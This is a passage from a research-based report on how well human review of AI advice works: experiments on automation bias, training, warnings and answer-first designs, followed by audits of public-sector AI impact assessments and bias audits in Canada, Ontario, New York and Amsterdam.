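| Gaudeul and colleagues | A grade for each applicant | Chose one of two applicants | No better at choosing than without AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A suggested rating, sometimes wrong | Gave a final rating | Most wrong suggestions got through |
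| Bird task in Vaccaro and colleagues | A suggested answer | Gave a final answer | Fewer errors than either alone |
| Gommers and colleagues | A risk score and help with detection | Read every image, and some twice | More cancers found than by two radiologists |

How easily a person can check the AI's advice seems to matter. Sánchez suggests that AI helps when it points to a particular spot, because the doctor can look at it again in seconds. Trials in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, fit this account. In one trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients examined with AI prompts and 40.4 per cent of those examined without them. Checking a complete diagnosis, by contrast, takes nearly as much thought as making one. Checking was harder still for the professionals in the hiring experiment, who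 could not tell from anything on their screen whether an applicant was quick at arithmetic.

But the radiologists who received false ratings had the image in front of them and could have judged it themselves, so being able to check is evidently not enough if the suggestion shapes what a person sees. ScreenTrustCAD avoided this problem because, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists judged the images before they saw the AI's results. Other experiments have tested whether ordinary reviewers do better when they have to commit to an answer first.

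The reviewer's own skill also matters. People improved on the AI's results when identifying birds, a task they already did better than the AI, but worsened its results when spotting fake reviews. In the hiring experiment, professionals working alone did no better than random selection. Before relying on human review, an employer could cheaply test reviewers and the AI separately on cases with known answers and compare the results.

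Dividing a task between a person and an AI may work better than having the person repeat all of the AI's work. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Their 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance.

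An employer that copied the Swedish design would have a recruiter read every application and use the AI's score to choose which ones get a second reader. This would protect applicants better than asking one recruiter to approve a list of rejections. But the Swedish programme saved time because it started with two readers for every image. Most employers have at most one recruiter reading each application, so the design would add work.

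These studies also differ in their tasks, participants and stakes, so comparing them can only suggest which conditions matter. Most were short, and a reviewer's skill may change over the years. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began to use AI prompts in colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, and a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, as Mitchell and her co-authors predict for people who review AI agents, a reviewer who passes a test in the first month may fail it a year later.

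## Experiments on training, warnings and interface design

Organisations usually respond to careless use of AI by training people, warning them, or changing what appears on the screen and when. Experiments can test these remedies by randomly assigning people to receive them, but the best-known trial with trained users randomised a different factor.

### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

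For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

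Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (uncertainty range 8 to 20). Both groups had sound advice on the remaining three cases, so the gap on the flawed cases was probably about twice the average across all cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger still among physicians who read the errors.

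Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the gap shows the effect of bad information, not automation bias. Their criticism is fair, because in the experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians did about as badly when they thought the wrong advice came from a human expert. To demonstrate automation bias, the trial would have needed a group that got the same errors from a person, or a record of checks that physicians skipped because they had ChatGPT.

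The remedy depends on why the physicians followed the wrong advice. If they skipped checks, a hospital should work on how they review advice. If they weighed the advice sensibly and it still misled them, more suspicion could lead them to reject good advice too, and the hospital would do better to look for a more accurate system.

The trial also provides little evidence on whether the course worked. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specified that every physician would complete the training before the researchers formed the two groups. Without an untrained group, it is unknown whether physicians who had skipped the course would have lost 14 points, more or fewer. Still, wrong advice affected these physicians even after 20 hours of training, which is relevant to employers who offer a much shorter course to meet the EU's AI literacy duty.

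### Comparisons with untrained users

Puppart and Aru (2025) compared taught and untaught users in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly gave Estonian students in their last year of school either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answer to each on the screen. Four of the answers were wrong.

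Students who had read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong answers, against 56 per cent in the other group. The study included only 36 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the title of Puppart and Aru's paper is too definite. They would have needed about 260 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of the size they saw.

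The clearer effect was that taught students rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers, 37 per cent compared with 19 per cent among untaught students. How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an office gets 100 answers from an AI application, five of them wrong, and its staff respond to training as these students did, they would reject about 17 more correct answers and catch less than half of one additional error. That might still be worthwhile where a missed error could kill someone, but in most offices people would soon stop using the application or stop following the training.

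A short text may be a poor form of training. The students spent a little over four minutes on the longer one, although Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance on other AI systems. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

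| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggested prompt that lacked information | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a suggested prompt that was complete | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |

The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher marks. They seem to have become better at telling good answers from bad ones, whereas the Estonian students became more suspicious. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues did not measure whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, which is probably the habit an employer would most want.

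The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not clearly catch more errors. A feedback form at the end of a course is therefore a weak substitute for testing whether students catch planted mistakes.

Training can also aim to keep people from asking unsuitable questions. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults to an animation about putting health questions to ChatGPT, a set of images on the same subject, or a comparison group. Among the 592 people analysed, the intention to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems averaged 2.42 and 2.69 on a five-point scale in the two taught groups,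 and 3.12 in the comparison group. This is encouraging, but the study measured what people said they would do just after the lesson, and they may act differently when they have a symptom such as chest pain.

### A traffic light for each case

Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy in a second trial, published in June 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 AI-trained physicians in the trial worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and everyone got three recommendations with deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a prompt that steers behaviour without forcing anyone. It showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. It also gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average verdict of three language models from different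 families.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anything from barely noticeable to very useful. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different comparisons, so this result does not show that the nudge recovers half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

The physicians received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it pointed to particular recommendations, whereas the accuracy figure applied equally to good and bad ones. But the light also effectively gave the physicians a second opinion from three other AI systems, and they might have improved simply by following it. In that case, the trial is better evidence for an additional automatic check than for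 more careful human judgement.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, ChatGPT and the other models may get the same case wrong, and the physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A trial with naturally occurring errors could show how often this happens.

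### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also require users to record their own answer before the AI's recommendation appears. This is one form of cognitive forcing, an approach borrowed from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgements. In theory, someone who already has an answer will treat the recommendation as a second opinion and look again when the two differ. Green considered the idea promising, as did Mitchell's team.

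Much of the early support for forcing designs comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, participants had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either. Others had no AI.

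| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Over all the meals, forcing made practically no difference, so participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they found the right ingredient in about 67 per cent of those meals, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once.

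The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that having people answer first works better than the other two. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. Participants also tended to give lower ratings to the designs with which they caught more errors, so an employer that let staff choose their own design might end up with the least protective one.

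A trial published in November 2026 had less favourable results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then made it deteriorate. It was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before answering, while the other half answered first and could then revise.

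Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first set to 58 per cent in the last. Requiring participants to answer before seeing the AI's verdict did not help overall. In the last set, those participants were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the verdict first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so it does not establish that answering first does harm. But it does make a substantial benefit unlikely in the last set, where participants most needed help.

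The participants who answered first stayed about as accurate in their initial answers throughout, so their listening had not become worse, but they then gave up correct answers. In the last set, there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so anyone who switched to agree with it changed a right answer to a wrong one. The participants' confidence in their own initial judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led them to doubt themselves first.

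Only six of the 48 people mentioned the deterioration unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, even though the last set contained an additional clue, a picture of the heart sound that did not match the recording. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility for detecting deterioration, because they can track an AI system's results across many patients.

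The results of the two experiments may differ because of how sure people could be of their own answers. Someone who sees a bowl of rice in a photograph has good reason to reject a suggestion that ignores it. A student who hears a faint murmur has more room for doubt, especially after reading that the AI is 96 per cent accurate. The comparison is loose, though, because the heart experiment also had a far higher share of wrong advice and always presented the advice in the same order, from best to worst.

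Advice may also help more when it is shown early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions from diagnostic software helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had. If so, asking people for their own answer first may protect them against bad advice partly by making them less receptive to any advice. It might still be worthwhile because, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, doctors who keep making their own diagnoses may keep their skills, though their trial did not test this.

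### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Designers often add explanations to AI output, hoping that users will spot faulty reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues compared output formats in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account of how the model reached one diagnosis.

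| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list of possible diagnoses did badly, although doctors are used to working with such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for other diagnoses. A recruiter who gets five recommended applicants might similarly forget to check the others.

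Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only a diagnosis, so the reasoning apparently did not help them spot errors. They were, however, more willing to accept correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning. Even when the explanation for a correct diagnosis was wrong, 94 per cent followed the diagnosis, compared with 81 per cent with the diagnosis alone.

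The advice was also slightly better in the step-by-step group, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed some of its answers. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. The advantage was no longer significant when they analysed only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this restriction also removed many of the cases in which AI support made the most difference. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have tended to raise their scores.

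Links to sources may be more useful than explanations because readers can check them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. But users have to open the sources to check them. In a shopping research experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people using an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on difficult tasks where the tool's accuracy was low.

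### Warnings and disclaimers

Warnings are a common safeguard partly because they cost almost nothing to add. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar warning at the bottom of the chat window with 186 medical students in Turkey. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

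The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9 per cent of cases with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it. The difference is tiny, but the uncertainty range is wide enough that the warning could have cut the odds of changing by more than half or raised them more than 2.5-fold. The warning also had little overreliance to correct, because these students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people in similar experiments usually give to advice. And because the researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. The trial is reasonable evidence that a standard warning doesn't affect people who are already sceptical, but it cannot show whether the warning would help someone who trusts the chatbot too much.

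Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) obtained a more positive result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, using tasks with right answers. Their 400 participants attempted two difficult questions from an American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some participants, chosen at random, got the plain advice. The others got it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that left them to work out the answer.

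The changes to the advice reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people use less of it, good and bad. The disclaimer was the only change that helped people distinguish good advice from bad, and it did so only on the law school questions. Guidance without a direct answer made people better at trusting themselves when they should, but they took considerably longer. There were two questions of each type, so it's hard to know whether the disclaimer helped because the law school questions tested logical reasoning or because of something specific to those two questions.

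Stronger warnings don't necessarily work better. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to question every piece of AI advice while they classified shapes and judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their research centre, TRR 318, the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice and tended to worsen their performance. Participants noticed without any instruction that the AI was getting worse, and trusted it less. Their trust did not fully recover when it improved again. They were evidently better at detecting a failing system than the physicians with the heart sounds, perhaps because they could judge many of the shapes and pictures for themselves.

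There is less evidence on medical disclaimers for the general public. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to rate 15 invented chatbot answers about complaints such as chest pain and rashes. In some scenarios but not others, respondents were more willing to seek a second opinion when the answer included a disclaimer. The researchers did not vary the disclaimers independently of accuracy and tone, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect. For a headache with visual disturbances, 36 per cent of respondents thought the inaccurate advice was accurate, which illustrates the problem a disclaimer would have to solve.

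Chatbot companies appear to be abandoning such disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the change to make people worry less about false medical advice (quoted in O'Donnell, *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*). The experiments provide only weak evidence that a generic disclaimer prevented much harm, and no evidence that removing it makes anyone safer. A company that drops its disclaimer should replace it with something better.

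Labels that mark a picture or article as AI-generated have a different purpose. They show how the content was made, but not whether it is accurate. True and false news summaries could carry the same label, so a label that made readers distrust everything AI-generated would have the same drawback as the Estonian students' general suspicion. The results for chatbot warnings can't be applied to these labels, because chatbot users already know that the answer comes from an AI.

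### From one session to a working habit

Nearly all of these experiments took place in a single sitting, and the longest gap between lesson and test was two days, in the French school. With repeated use, people may stop noticing a warning that they read carefully during an experiment, and employees who have to enter their own answer first may learn to type anything that makes the AI's answer appear. Experience could also make people more careful than training would, for example after they have sent out a wrong figure from an AI summary.

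The high share of errors in these experiments also makes it hard to predict users' habits at work. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the recommendations, and half of ChatGPT's answers in the Estonian study were wrong. Participants in both studies, like the radiologists to whom Dratsch and colleagues showed false mammogram ratings, saw far more errors than they would with a good system in practice. When an application is right 98 times out of 100, checking usually finds no error, so a trained user may gradually stop checking. A session with six cases is too short to show whether this happens.

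Volunteers may be unusually willing to make an effort. Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, ten took part, and only students who chose to respond entered the study. Compulsory courses for employees also include people who resent the training or answer email while the video plays. The researchers excluded five Estonian students who skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds. That is reasonable when testing whether the text works on people who read it, but an employer judging a course has to include those who skim it.

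A large employer could test for lasting effects by introducing a course or a new screen in a randomly chosen half of its offices and planting a few errors at intervals over a year. It would also need to measure how many correct answers reviewers reject and how much time they spend, since the shorter experiments repeatedly found that people became more careful by using less of the good advice. The other offices could get the course or screen at the end of the year if it worked.

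## Audits and document studies of impact assessments

Departments and companies write impact assessments one at a time for real projects, so researchers can't easily assign them at random as they do with warnings or training courses. Most of the evidence therefore comes from counting or reading the published documents, or from auditing the offices responsible for them. Canada is a good place to start because its federal government publishes the assessment questions and the completed forms.

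### How Canada's assessment works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an assessment, in the form of an online questionnaire, before putting into service any system that makes administrative decisions about clients or helps officials make them. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, gives the number of questions and the points available in each area.

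| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk, total** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation, total** | **41** | **77** |

The risk questions cover matters such as whether the system can explain its results, whether it uses personal information, and how long a decision would affect someone. The mitigation questions cover, for example, whom the department consulted and how people can challenge a decision.

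The risk points add up to a raw score. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 of 77) may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that. Each level has its own duties. Three of these follow, taken from the directive as amended in 2023.

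| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a person | By a person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

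A hypothetical department wants a program to decide applications for a farm grant. Its answers add up to 95 risk points, or 56 per cent of the maximum, which puts the program at Level III, where an official has to make every final decision. The program stays at that level if the department has 61 mitigation points. A 62nd point reduces the score by 15 per cent, to 48 per cent of the maximum, which moves the program to Level II and allows it to make decisions without an official. That point could come from better privacy protection, which does not make the decisions more accurate.

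The Secretariat also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Data questions account for almost a third of the risk points, so a team that has never examined its data can end up with a lower impact level than a team that looked and found problems. Departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers on request, which limits careless answers but doesn't help much when a department doesn't know the answer.

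Departments fill in the questionnaire twice, at the beginning of the design phase, when the plan is still easy to change, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the second version and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive also requires them to publish information on how effective the system is. This is closer to an outcome measure, although a system can meet its programme's goals and still treat a small group badly.

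### How many assessments exist, and when they appear

Canadian federal departments were slow to submit impact assessments. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021) found that only one had been submitted by February 2021, by the Treasury Board itself. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* (The Conversation) later counted 18. *AI Governance on the Ground* (World Privacy Forum, 2024) counted 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

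In November 2025, the government listed 409 AI systems, spread over 42 federal bodies, in its first AI register. Comparing the 22 assessments with this total doesn't give a coverage rate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole register and found that 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use. Many of these probably make no decisions about anyone. The register also includes systems still in development, and the directive doesn't cover systems that departments developed or bought before it took effect. To work out how many assessments are missing, someone would have to check whether the directive applies to each system in the register.

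There is even less information on how often assessments are late. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication among the challenges. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the 2023 amendments then required departments to publish the assessment and the findings of outside experts before launch. This suggests that some assessments had been appearing too late to be useful, but it doesn't show how many. An assessment finished after launch can still inform the public, but it can't have influenced the design.

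Das and colleagues criticise the register because its entries describe what each system can do and who built it, but include little about how much discretion officials keep, what training they get or how uncertain the results are. They warn that such a register could become a "performative compliance exercise". That is a fair concern about the document, but they didn't observe the offices it covers, and a department may train its staff well without recording it there.

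The evidence from the United States covers federal AI rules in general. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true share could be higher. A 2024 memorandum told agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but removed those two duties after about a year, which makes it hard to study whether they worked.

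The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in October 2024 that Dutch central government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems. Dutch bodies can use a detailed form, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. After a pilot, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended clarifying how this form relates to privacy, risk and conformity assessments, and sharing work when several municipalities use the same algorithm. These suggestions are sensible for officials who face four overlapping forms, but they do not address how completing the forms affects the algorithms.

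### Ontario: missing assessments and weak ones

The most detailed government audit, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), examined the purchase of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the notes. The Canadian province approved 20 vendors, including five that hadn't submitted the required assessments of security threats and privacy risks.

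The scoring made this possible. The threat and privacy assessments together were worth 10 of 530 points, the accuracy of the notes 20, and a presence in Ontario 159. There was no minimum for any single criterion at this stage. A vendor that scored zero for security, accuracy and bias controls could still have collected 437 points, more than the 371 needed for approval.

Evaluators had also played the same two simulated consultations to every vendor's system. Nine of the 20 approved systems made things up, such as a referral nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded the wrong drug. All 20 made at least one kind of error, including those from the 15 vendors that submitted their assessments. The assessments covered security and privacy, so it would be unfair to blame them for these errors, but a hospital that saw a complete file might easily assume that someone had also checked that the notes were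 accurate.

The auditors found a different weakness in a facial recognition service that will verify people's identity before they use government services online. The problems were recorded in test reports, but nobody with the power to act on them did so. The vendor's 2022 report described its sample of 214 people as "too small", and one of its 2023 tests covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. Ontario's rules require representative testing, yet the ministry didn't challenge the reports and had no plan for better tests or for monitoring bias after launch.

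Assessments also can't protect people from tools that nobody submitted for assessment. Ontario had approved one generative AI website for its staff, a version of Microsoft Copilot Chat with extra data protection. But between April and August 2025, unapproved sites, which the province hadn't blocked, accounted for 94 per cent of staff use of popular generative AI sites. This figure comes from network monitoring, so unlike the surveys of rule-breaking, it doesn't depend on staff answering honestly. It doesn't show how often staff uploaded confidential information, because the ministry didn't monitor that.

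### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City tried something more ambitious than a self-completed form. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

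If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 21 per cent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

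*Null Compliance* (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). The researchers did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the score equally with an interview can use the same product without an audit, and outsiders can't see the weights. Other employers may have had no such tool, or may have sent their notices by email. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation.

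Employers may also have commissioned audits without publishing them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff's lawyers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that 96 per cent of the 386 ratios in the reports from the student investigation were above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fair, or because employers with worse results did not publish them.

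Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 bias audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Missing data was a serious problem, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. In a hypothetical audit, 45 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.89, comfortably above 0.8. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, and 30 of them advanced. If half of these 100 were women, but only five of the 30 who advanced were, the true rates are 70 of 150 men and 45 of 150 women, and the ratio drops to 0.64. Including the missing applicants could equally have improved the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could be below 0.8 after allowing for such gaps, but not that they are.

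Some employers or auditors also replaced each old report with the new one at the same web address. The city apparently keeps no public archive, so people can check whether a tool became fairer over the years only if a researcher saved the earlier reports.

Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office later examined how the city enforced the law up to June 2025. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, but because the hotline worked so badly, this is little evidence of whether employers complied.

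The department had also checked 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Researchers had already identified these companies as publishing audits, so they were probably among the more conscientious. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, but declined to investigate why so few people complain.

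Local Law 144 is therefore a poor test of whether bias audits reduce discrimination, since so few employers are publicly known to have had one. It is a much better test of rules that let companies decide whether they are covered and have the regulator mostly wait for complaints, and it provides fairly strong evidence against such rules. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made no difference.

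### Do the templates help people foresee harm?

An impact assessment is of little use if its writers overlook the important harms, even if it is compulsory and completed on time. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) tested this with 38 university students. The students played roles such as product manager or machine learning scientist, and each team completed one of three existing impact assessment templates for one of two imaginary generative AI systems. Questionnaires before and after the exercise suggested that it changed some students' views of the systems' risks and of how much responsibility AI experts have for preventing harm.

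The students also criticized the templates' format and content, and doubted whether filling them in would do much to foresee or prevent harm. The study had no comparison group that discussed the system for the same amount of time without a template, so the discussion alone could have produced the change. Students in an elective course on AI ethics are probably also more willing to look for problems than a product team with a launch date.

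Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that teams with a mix of backgrounds produce better assessments, and the Treasury Board Secretariat advises departments to form such teams. The officials were speaking from experience, and nobody appears to have compared mixed teams with others on the same system. Their claim is plausible because team members may know different things. For example, a programmer may know that the training data stop in 2019, and a caseworker may know that the rules for disabled applicants changed in 2021. They would need both facts to see that the data predate the current rules.

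A useful experiment would take systems whose failures are already known, remove their names, and give the original plans to teams of practitioners. Some teams would use a template and others would start from a blank page, all with two hours to work. Researchers could then count how many of the actual failures each team predicted. They would also need to count false alarms, since a template with 106 questions could lead a team to list 40 harms and make the important one hard to find. They could also check whether teams with the same template all miss the same failures. If they do, making one template compulsory for a whole government would lead its departments to miss the same harms, even as it helped them predict others.

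In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) also ask how an organisation responds once it has the evidence, drawing on their work on an assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government developed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that should be checked more closely for error or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project's history in June 2025. The developers followed much of the advice in the guidance frameworks. They left nationality, gender and age out of the model, consulted outside experts, and asked a council that represents welfare recipients for its opinion, which was strongly negative.

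The developers also tested the model for bias. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, even though it didn't use nationality, presumably because other details in the files correlated with it. The developers reweighted the training cases until the gap had largely disappeared. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The trial also didn't show that the model chose cases better than caseworkers did, and the city abandoned it.

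One can see this as a failure of the safeguards, since the city spent years and a good deal of money on consultation, assessment and testing and still had no fair model. Worse, the tests before the pilot had made the model look acceptable. Reweighting corrects for patterns in old cases, which next year's applicants may not follow. A city that had completed every form and stopped at the laboratory results would have launched a biased system believing it was fair. The welfare recipients' council had objected at the beginning, so one could argue that the city spent heavily to reach the same answer the council had already given it.

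The other reading is that the safeguards worked, because an application that would have treated people unfairly never went into general use. On this view, an impact assessment shouldn't be judged by whether the system turns out well, since an assessment can succeed by finding faults in the system.

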